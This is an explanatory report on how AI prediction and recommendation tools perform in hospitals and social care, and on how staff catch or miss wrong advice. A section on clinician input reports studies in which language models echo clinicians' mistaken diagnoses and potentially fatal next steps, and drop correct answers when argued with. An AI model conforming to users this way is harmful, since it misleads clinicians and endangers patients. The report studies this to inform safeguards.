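If nurses prevent the cardiac arrests that a warning system predicts, many of its alerts will look like false alarms, and a hospital that monitors only accuracy may switch off a system that saves lives. The best test of whether the system helps patients is to give access to some randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Gallo and colleagues compared Stanford patients just above and just below the alert threshold for a similar purpose.

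Nobody seems to know how often harmful self-fulfilling predictions occur in practice. The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations that such cases can arise with ordinary treatment effects. They also cite a real practice with the same structure, in which doctors use prognostic scores to spare small-cell lung cancer patients with a poor outlook from burdensome treatment. The same could easily happen in social care. If a council offered rehabilitation only to people predicted to regain their independence, most of the others would probably never regain it.

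### How predictable are people's lives?

Social workers often need to look several years ahead, and the best-known test of such long-range prediction gave poor results. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition based on the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers received 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, eviction from the family home and material hardship, such as difficulty paying bills. They had the true outcomes for half of the families and predicted those for the rest.

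The organisers scored 160 teams on R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for every family and 1 for a model that predicts perfectly. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to what happened.

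A prediction with a low R² can still be useful. In the training data, 6% of families had been evicted and 23% had a caregiver in job training, and *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* notes that such differences make R² hard to compare between outcomes. The invented screening software with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have an R² of only about 0.10, although the people it flags have seven times the average risk. The competition's results are therefore more discouraging for someone who wants to know what will happen to a particular child than for a service deciding which 500 families to offer a voluntary visit.

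Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed, focusing on children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. They divide prediction error into two parts. Learning error is the gap between a model's estimate and the true average outcome for people with identical recorded data. Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among those people, which no model can reduce without different information.

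Some of the irreducible error came from events after the last interview at age nine. One girl's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and the girl eventually dropped out of high school. A boy with a predicted average grade of 3.15 reported 1.75 for a term in which he attended online school from the basement and played video games. The data captured other facts only crudely. A girl who fought physically with her mother had described their relationship as "not very close" because the survey had no worse option.

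A social worker who visits these homes would know such things. That is a good argument for letting her depart from a score, though weaker than it seems, because the interviewers heard these stories after the outcomes had happened, when a bad year is easy to explain. Other teenagers lose a father and keep their grades up. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of missing facts that would have greatly improved the predictions, and they expect human forecasts of people's lives to be inaccurate as well.

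Collecting data on more people reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Collecting more facts about each person reduces irreducible error, but it also divides them into smaller groups, whose averages are harder to estimate.

### Scoring pain from a face

Automated pain scoring estimates a person's current pain, so later events cannot make the estimate wrong, but nobody can check it by asking the person. PainChek, an app for people with dementia, scans the face for three seconds, checking for nine muscle movements associated with pain. A member of staff then completes five checklists covering the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each sign adds one point to a total out of 42, and the app reports mild pain from 7 points, moderate from 12 and severe from 16.

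The AI contributes at most nine points. If it detected every facial sign and the staff member ticked nothing else, the result would be mild pain, so the result depends mostly on human observation.

*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients with dementia* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) compared the PainChek app with PAINAD, an established scale that staff complete by watching the patient, in 63 patients at two London hospitals. The correlation between the two, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.79 just after patients had moved but only 0.53 at rest. Scores from two people using the app on the same patient also agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.71 at rest and 0.82 after movement. Sampson and colleagues conclude that the app is valid and reliable for these patients.

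The detailed results justify more caution about patients at rest. The app's category was "no pain" in 86% of assessments, while PAINAD indicated pain in 40% of patients. Two raters using the app chose the same category 78% of the time, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance because so many patients were in one category. Their agreement was 0.15 out of 1 on a statistic that subtracts chance agreement, and 0.76 on a different statistic designed for such lopsided data.

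It is impossible to tell which scale was wrong when they disagreed about a patient, because PAINAD has its own weaknesses and both scales depend on observers. The study can show that the two scales give similar results, but not that either detects what the patient feels. The evidence from care homes has the same limitation. *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021) reports 302 paired assessments, but from only 22 residents, and two of the researchers had helped to design the tool.

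The tool could miss pain or indicate pain where there is none. Parkinson's disease often makes the face less mobile, so a scan may miss pain in someone with the disease. Breathlessness can cause distress that looks like pain, and Sampson and colleagues note that observational tools assume pain is the cause of discomfort. A care worker who relies on the score might give a painkiller to someone who needs help with breathing. A low score is also a weak reason to refuse pain relief when a daughter insists that her mother makes that face only when she is in pain.

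The usual alternative to automated pain assessment is a busy nurse who has never met the patient, and hospital staff often miss pain in people with dementia. Atee, Hoti and Hughes (2018) argue in *A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System* that existing assessments were inadequate and underused. *Faces of Pain in Dementia* adds that automated scanning can counter observers' tendency to underestimate pain. An imperfect tool may well be an improvement if it makes someone look properly at a patient for a minute.

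### Human judgement has the same limits

The comparison with the busy nurse applies to much more than pain. Doctors neglect base rates too. A social worker may judge who needs help by who has received it in the past, and a surgeon who never operates on frail patients cannot find out which of them would have recovered.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for statistical prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared trained professionals' forecasts with those of simple formulas, and the formulas almost always did as well or better. Later reviews had broadly similar results. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in between a third and a half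 of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from an interview. For mental health practitioners, Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found a 13% advantage for statistical methods in the most rigorous studies.

American judges decide whether to detain people before trial. Kleinberg and colleagues, whom Lundberg and colleagues cite, estimated that replacing the judges' decisions with a model's could cut detention by 40% without increasing crime.

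Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. If the formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but you know he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. But professionals tend to find such exceptions too often. The finding about interviews suggests that vivid personal detail can easily mislead them, so a home visit may not always improve a forecast.

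This evidence deserves a good deal of weight where people agree on the outcome and can observe it, but it is less decisive for care as a whole. A formula that is 10% more accurate than a poor forecaster may still be inaccurate. The studies also compare forecasts of an outcome already chosen, so they can't show whether it was the right outcome or whether treatment would change it. A formula also repeats its mistakes wherever it is used. A doctor who confuses cost with illness affects her own patients, while the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is of a type that affects millions.

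### What better models change

Meehl's formulas were simple, and recent evidence suggests that more complex models add little when predicting people's lives. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, returned to the Fragile Families data and predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the typical gain over a model that used a single variable was 0.01. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes included height, household income and whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent.

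Social services' models may predict better than those Cantrell and colleagues tested, because services often predict only weeks or months ahead and have records on far more people. But services must use past data to predict the future, whereas Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested their models on children of the same age in the same years. The study also left out newer kinds of model, including language models.

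Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tested some of these in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. They asked researchers to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years, using either a detailed survey or government records on about four million people. They scored the models on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of actual births a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen. On the government records, a fine-tuned language model and a model of people's life histories both scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of an older method. Performance barely improved once the training data exceeded about 100,000 people. Sivak and colleagues estimate that chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception alone would limit even an ideal model to between 0.88 and 0.96, well above the existing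 models' scores.

The survey was far smaller, but the best model trained on it scored 0.76. Much of its advantage came from a question about whether and when people intended to have children. A model using only the answer to that question scored 0.64, and most of the competitors' models did not score higher. If a service can ask people about their plans, their answers may improve its predictions more than another million records would.

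Language models may help by extracting information that older methods could not use. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports that models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as expert assessments did, or better. Case notes and letters contain much similar detail, so the poor results from survey data may understate what a model with access to them could do. However, the essays come from a single generation, and educational attainment is a more stable outcome to predict than a family crisis.

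Better models can reduce false alarms and learning error, and richer records can reduce some of the error that is irreducible with existing data. But records cannot include events that have not happened yet, such as a death. Greater accuracy also does not correct a badly chosen target or show whether a treatment works. Those problems require a different target or a trial, which a nurse or social worker looking at a single score cannot provide.

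## How staff recognise a wrong recommendation

Staff who review a recommendation may notice that it is wrong for the person in front of them, and any arrangement with a human in the loop depends on their doing so. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that such arrangements assume people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

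### Questioning a recommendation, step by step

Suppose an 84-year-old man in a care home has become confused and unsteady over two days. Software that reads the home's daily notes suggests a urine infection and recommends asking his doctor for antibiotics.

The nurse should form her own view, if possible before she reads the suggestion. She remembers that he started taking a sleeping tablet three days ago and suspects the tablet. If she had read the suggestion first, she might have looked for signs of infection and never thought of the tablet.

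She then compares the two views. On both, he is unwell and somebody needs to act today, but they differ on the cause and therefore the treatment.

Next the nurse looks for the reason she and the software disagree. The tablet appears only on the medicines chart, which the software doesn't read. The software has used a note she had not seen, in which a night worker recorded strong-smelling urine. In other cases, the nurse and the software have the same facts but give them different weight, or they are assessing different things, as when a tool predicts cost and a nurse is thinking about illness.

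Finally, she looks for evidence that neither she nor the software has used. Rereading the notes would add little, because the software has already used them. The most useful evidence would probably differ depending on whether the cause is an infection or the tablet. A fever or pain on passing urine would point to infection. A urine dipstick is a poor choice, since many older people have bacteria in their urine without being ill. If he is at his worst in the morning and clearer by evening, the tablet is more likely to be the cause. His daughter may also remember how he reacted to sleeping tablets in the past.

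A nurse may need to check the software's recommendation even when she agrees with it. If both her judgement and the recommendation were based on the same night worker's note, both could be wrong for the same reason.

In the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) calls much the same habits "calibrated reliance". Clinicians think of possible diagnoses before they look at the system's answer, weigh that answer with everything else they know, and check further whenever the two conflict. Sánchez presents this as a conceptual ideal, and nobody has shown that patients do better when clinicians follow it.

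### Measuring reliance with RAIR and RSR

People can go wrong by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls over-reliance and under-reliance. To measure both, researchers ask people for an answer, show them the AI's answer and let them answer again. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for such experiments in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets them out as formulas. In words, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) are:

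RAIR = cases where the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Here are invented results for a doctor who answers 100 questions:

| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Doctor's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
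| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Her RAIR is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%, and her RSR is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. Her accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, even though she gives up six of the ten right answers that the software contradicted. A doctor who followed the software every time would be 80% accurate, with an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether anyone is catching the software's errors.

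The two ratios also help in judging a safeguard. A safeguard that helps people tell good advice from bad should raise RSR without lowering RAIR. If RSR rises while RAIR falls, the safeguard may only have made people more reluctant to take any advice.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the person and the AI agree at the start. Both measures therefore leave out 70 of the 100 cases in the table. Nor can they be used in a hospital that shows staff the AI's answer straight away, because staff don't give a first answer of their own. Both also require a known right answer, and in social care there often isn't an agreed one.

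*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues, more fundamentally, that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions. It proposes separating how often someone follows the AI from how well they can tell which advice to follow. A low RSR could reflect a problem with either. Someone who follows every recommendation may need a reason to check them, whereas someone who checks carefully and still cannot tell which are wrong needs better evidence.

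### What staff do when the advice is wrong

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale, and showed them suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, radiologists at every level of experience rated most mammograms incorrectly, though the more experienced made fewer errors. Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

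Staff can also be misled when the software flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it supports the worry that a low score may reassure a nurse who would otherwise have called for help.

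Language models can mislead doctors who have been taught about the models' faults. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources as they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

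Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The scores cover all six cases, so the effect on the three with errors was probably larger. The physicians did not have to look at the recommendations, which makes the result more worrying for hospitals that treat optional use as a safeguard.

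Researchers have studied nurses less than doctors. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested 59 nurses and 9 physicians on 21 short cases each. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (half) and failed to accept 112 of 680 correct ones (about one in six). Those 112 include 26 cases in which a participant recorded no decision within the time limit.

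Participants also rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7 before learning whether it was right. They rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones, so on average they had some sense that something was wrong, but they often accepted them anyway. A hospital that surveys its staff's trust in a tool would therefore learn little about whether they reject its wrong recommendations.

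This pilot study had weaknesses. Participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their licences. They never gave their own diagnosis, so it's impossible to calculate RSR or to know how many could have solved the cases unaided. Most nurses also don't diagnose patients from a short paragraph as part of their job.

Staff did much better in a more realistic experiment. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a bedside monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations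 if a machine were about to carry them out, compared with 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% when requests for a senior colleague's opinion are also counted.

These errors were easier to catch because the unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that the system was untested on new patients. The physicians also had training and experience directly relevant to the decision. Colleagues were an important safeguard, especially for junior physicians, who asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%).

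Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the 38 physicians. These physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but when a recommendation was unsafe, they did not look more at the AI's explanations, the monitor or the patient's chart. They seem to have recognised an implausible dose from their own knowledge without investigating what had gone wrong. That works for a dose ten times too high, but probably not for a plausible dose that is wrong for the particular patient.

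Staff sometimes ignore good advice too. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a Danish trial of software that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more of them. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who also relied little on AI advice overall. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

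### How citations make wrong answers convincing

Many medical language models now show their sources, on the theory that doctors can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested what doctors do with those sources. They built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, checks whether the results are sufficient, searches again if they aren't, and answers with links to the passages it used.

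Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first gave their own answer, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought that answer was correct, and then kept or changed their own answer. The researchers planted no errors, but the published counts imply that CORA was wrong in about one case in eight.

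Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, 17 of them after CORA had given a wrong answer. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, so physicians were not simply following whatever they saw. The picture changes when the results are split by whether a physician had judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer:

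| | At least one supporting citation | No supporting citation | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR (adopted a right answer) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| RSR (resisted a wrong answer) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support its answer, and in 2 of 25 cases where none did.

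Physicians have reason to consider citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting citation and 65.8% of those where they did not. When only one of the two was right, physician or CORA, it was CORA in 121 of 144 cases with a supporting citation and 50 of 75 without one. Physicians resisted 92% of CORA's wrong answers that seemed unsupported, but they also failed to adopt two-thirds of its right answers that seemed unsupported. Apparent support made physicians more willing to accept CORA's answers in general, but did little to help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

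A citation can mislead when the cited passage covers the right disease or drug but does not contain the fact that settles the question. For example, a guideline may confirm that a cream treats rosacea, a facial skin condition, but not whether doctors should try it first. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable. A doctor can check a citation by asking whether the passage would still fit if one of the other answers were correct. If it would, the passage does not help the doctor choose between them.

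The size of the effect is uncertain. The RSR figures come from only 48 decisions, and the physicians rated the citations after they had seen CORA's answer. A physician already persuaded by the answer might well have rated the citation more generously, in which case the citation did not cause the change of mind. Researchers would have to vary the quality of the citations to settle this. Also, no group simply thought about each question twice, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from reconsidering.

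### When clinicians steer the AI

Checking an answer against the AI's is useful only if the AI reached its answer separately. Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, a model is right about 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They are both right 56% of the time and both wrong 6% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 56 of 62 cases, or about 90%. But if the model just repeats what the doctor tells it, they will always agree, the doctor will still be right only 70% of the time, and the agreement will look the same on the screen.

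*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models are swayed in this way. It tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult published cases. Each model first worked on a case alone, then was given it again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to carry out its own analysis. The share of runs in which models listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% without the clinician's list to 93.5% with it. For next steps, such as tests, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

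When models were given an expert's list of diagnoses that included the correct one, they became more likely to include it too, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, although some of this gain came from copying. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, they became less likely to include it, by an average of 5.4 points. This drop varied widely between models. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

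Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Lopez and colleagues had doctors grade the harm each bad next step could cause. Of the steps that could have killed a patient, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least some runs, and one configuration of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. A doctor who sees her own mistaken plan repeated in a confidently worded list has less reason to question it than if she had never asked the model.

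Arguing with the model is not a dependable test either. Lopez and colleagues challenged wrong models with an argument for the right diagnosis, and right models with an argument for a plausible wrong one, to measure the models' equivalents of RAIR and RSR. GPT-4o switched to the right diagnosis every time, but it also abandoned a right one 97% of the time. Versions of GPT-5 that spent longer reasoning abandoned a right diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they switched to the right one only about 27% of the time. A doctor could therefore learn almost nothing about who was right when GPT-4o changed its answer, and GPT-5 might have kept its answer even if it was wrong.

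The simplest protection is for the doctor to give the model the facts of the case and get its answer before telling it what she thinks. Lopez and colleagues recommend this "model-first" approach for models that conform easily. The doctor can still form her own view before reading the model's answer. She can write it down where the model cannot see it, ask the model, and then compare the two.

If a clinician has already shared her view with a model, saying that she is unsure of it can help. When Lopez and colleagues told three models that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning, the models regained their ability to include the correct diagnosis after a misleading list and still benefited from an expert's list. They were also less likely to repeat harmful steps consistently, although GPT-5 still repeated many of the most serious ones.

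Another method is to run the same case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half the runs. With this method, models repeated an average of 5.3% of potentially fatal steps, down from 32.1%, while 73.1% of the helpful steps were kept. Hospitals could automate this, but it would not remove errors that a model makes every time.

### Do the proposed safeguards work?

Explanations did little to protect clinicians from wrong recommendations in a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, even though a doctor who can see why software reached a diagnosis should be able to notice bad reasons. The study asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute breathing failure. Some received predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia too readily in very old patients. Without explanations, the biased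 predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With heatmaps showing that irrelevant parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, they lowered it by 9.1 points. The difference between the two results could easily be chance.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, also found heatmaps unhelpful. They showed arm and hand X-rays to 94 radiographers and students, first alone, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's stated diagnosis and percentage confidence. When the AI was right, accuracy stayed at 49.2% with the heatmap and rose to 62.6% with the stated diagnosis. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% with the heatmap and 57.5% with the stated diagnosis, though these falls were not statistically significant. Many participants viewed the X-rays on phones or home computers, which may explain the low accuracy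 throughout.

*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes an experiment in which explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. Like the other results, this suggests that explanations influence whether people accept good advice more than whether they resist bad advice. Persuasive citations may even reduce resistance to bad advice. Explanations could still help where staff rely too little on AI. The Danish dispatchers' alerts came without reasons, and Hildt suggests that this may partly explain why the dispatchers ignored them, though nobody investigated. An explanation that sets out each step of an argument probably gives a doctor more to check than a coloured patch on an X-ray does, so these results are not grounds for rejecting every format.

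There is better evidence for showing staff a signal of how far to trust each answer, provided the signal doesn't come from the model that gave the answer. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, the AI was 99.3% confident in one of its wrong diagnoses, so staff could not have relied on its confidence to spot the error. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians, chosen at random, also saw the model's usual accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings.

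The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. This is the most encouraging result for any of the safeguards. But the published summary gives only the overall score, so it is unclear whether physicians rejected more wrong advice, accepted more good advice, or both. The overall gain suggests that the signals did more than make physicians suspicious of everything. The signals would fail whenever the other models made the same error, and a green light beside a wrong answer might do the same damage as a misleading citation.

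Recording one's own view before seeing the AI's takes little effort and makes disagreement visible. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from two other common arrangements, in which the AI's answer appears with the case or only when a physician asks for it. None of the experiments described here compared these arrangements directly, so they cannot show how much recording a view first helps staff resist wrong recommendations. It is clearly not enough by itself, because every physician in the study by Chanda and colleagues had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, and most still gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to contradict it. The stronger reason to record a first view is that a hospital cannot measure RAIR and RSR without it.

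There is even less evidence for forced pauses. Chanda and colleagues propose requiring an explicit check before a physician changes an answer, but have not tested it. Their study made physicians stop and rate every citation, which did not prevent the problem and may even have drawn more attention to persuasive passages. The intensive care physicians likewise spent longer looking at unsafe recommendations, but did not spend longer looking at the patient's data. A pause is more likely to help if staff have to use it to look at evidence that the AI has not used. For instance, the care-home nurse could be asked to check the medicines chart before she can accept the AI's suggestion of an infection. Only delaying the "accept" button would probably slow down the acceptance of good and bad advice equally.

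Training has produced disappointing results, though nobody has tested it fairly. The physicians in the 2025 trial were still misled after 20 hours of training, but as Sánchez notes, the trial included no untrained physicians, so training may have reduced the harm without removing it. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every case whether the recommendation had been right, but the gap between participants' trust in right and wrong recommendations did not clearly widen during the study. Knowledge of the subject may help more than general warnings and feedback. The mammogram experiment with radiologists offers some evidence for this, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more senior trainees in breast imaging were much less prone to automation bias, although that study tested only 20 people. If expertise is the best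 defence, staff who lose skill by relying on AI would become worse at recognising wrong recommendations.

### From written cases to real patients

Most of these experiments used written cases, and their results could overstate or understate how well staff catch errors in practice. The rate of planted errors was 12 in 40 for the mammograms and half or more in the trials with nurses and AI-trained physicians, far higher than in a tool that a hospital would keep using. Frequent errors may make people more alert, so staff who see one bad recommendation a month could be less alert than these results suggest. But no patient can be harmed in a written case, so participants may accept a doubtful answer that they would have checked for a real patient.

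Written cases also remove much of what helps staff to notice an error. Chanda et al. told physicians not to consult books or colleagues, so they could not seek new evidence. On a ward, a doctor can examine the patient again, order a test or wait two hours. This may partly explain the high rate of safe decisions in the intensive care simulation, where physicians could ask for senior help, although the errors there were also easier to spot.

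*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that tested whether physicians who had a chatbot's assessment simply adopted it. The researchers trained software to tell these physicians' notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences between the two groups in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison could easily have missed a small number of patients whose physicians accepted a serious error.

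The experiments are therefore better evidence that staff can be misled, and of which conditions make this more likely, than of how often it happens. They apply less directly to social care, because all of them tested health staff on questions with an accepted answer. A social worker reading an AI summary of a family's file often cannot know what the right decision would be. She can still check a statement the summary attributes to the mother by opening the original note or asking the mother.

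## The authority, time and skill needed to pause or override

Recognising that a recommendation is wrong helps a patient only if staff can also pause or override it. A nurse may lack permission to depart from a protocol, or have nobody senior to call. She may be short of time or colleagues, or the software may have no way to reject its output. Even if she can reject it, she needs a safe alternative, and she may fear being disciplined for using it. Any one of these obstacles can be enough to stop her, so an "override" button achieves little if her manager penalises her for pressing it.

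### Permission, and someone to call

Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in his hospital's emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and warned that her kidneys could not clear so much fluid, which might then collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

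The alert may well have been right about sepsis. The danger came from a protocol that attached the same treatment to every alert, so a more accurate model would not have protected this woman. Hart needed a way to accept the warning but stop the fluids. His only option was to defy an instruction, and the case ended well partly because a doctor happened to be within earshot. This is Hart's account; the hospital would not discuss the case, but said AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it.

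Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a 2023 Wall Street Journal report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. She was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the software had not taken her patient's leukaemia into account. She understood that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She complied and drew the patient's blood, and the test for sepsis was negative. UC Davis said that it recommends such protocols but does not require them, and that it disciplines nurses for an override only if it is "blatantly against standards of care".

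Both accounts may be sincere, because a hospital can permit something without its nurses knowing or believing that it has. Such a permission has no effect on what they do.

The negative test does not show that Beebe should have been free to skip it. At Stanford's threshold, about 80% of deterioration alerts are false alarms, but a hospital could still reasonably want a quick check after each one. A blood test carries some risk for a patient with leukaemia, but much less than a large volume of fluid does for someone whose kidneys are failing. A sensible rule might let any nurse stop the fluids immediately but require them to call a doctor before skipping the test.

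Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. His hospital's policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. If his estimate is right, the alerts are much more precise than Stanford's. 404 Media reported that Kaiser has estimated its monitoring system saves 500 lives a year. That is the company's own figure, but even a fraction of it would justify checking every flagged patient, provided the hospital employs enough staff to do so.

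### Three hours of checking

Suppose a nurse receives 60 AI outputs in a 12-hour shift, including alerts, summaries and draft notes, and needs three minutes to check each one against the patient or the record. Checking them all takes three hours, a quarter of her shift. On a ward with eight such nurses, that is 24 hours of work, or two extra nurses on every shift. Without extra staff, a nurse who can spare only 30 minutes can check ten outputs properly or give all 60 half a minute each. If one output in 20 is wrong, three hours of checking will uncover at most three errors.

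Employers often promise this review without working out how much time it will take. Advocate Health, an American hospital group, says in Fierce Healthcare's *AI won’t fix nurse burnout. Nurses will* that it is "non-negotiable" for nurses to review and edit every AI-drafted note about care they gave. It also reports that the software saves time. Scientific American cites studies of similar note-taking tools that found they saved between almost no time and 22 minutes a day. Twenty-two minutes would be enough for seven of the 60 checks.

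Estimates of the time AI saves also need to subtract the time staff spend checking its work. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, says an AI agent that phones heart patients before a procedure saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Denash Forbes, a nurse there, testified to the city council that nurses still have to check the agent's work. Social workers who use AI to draft their records have to check the drafts too.

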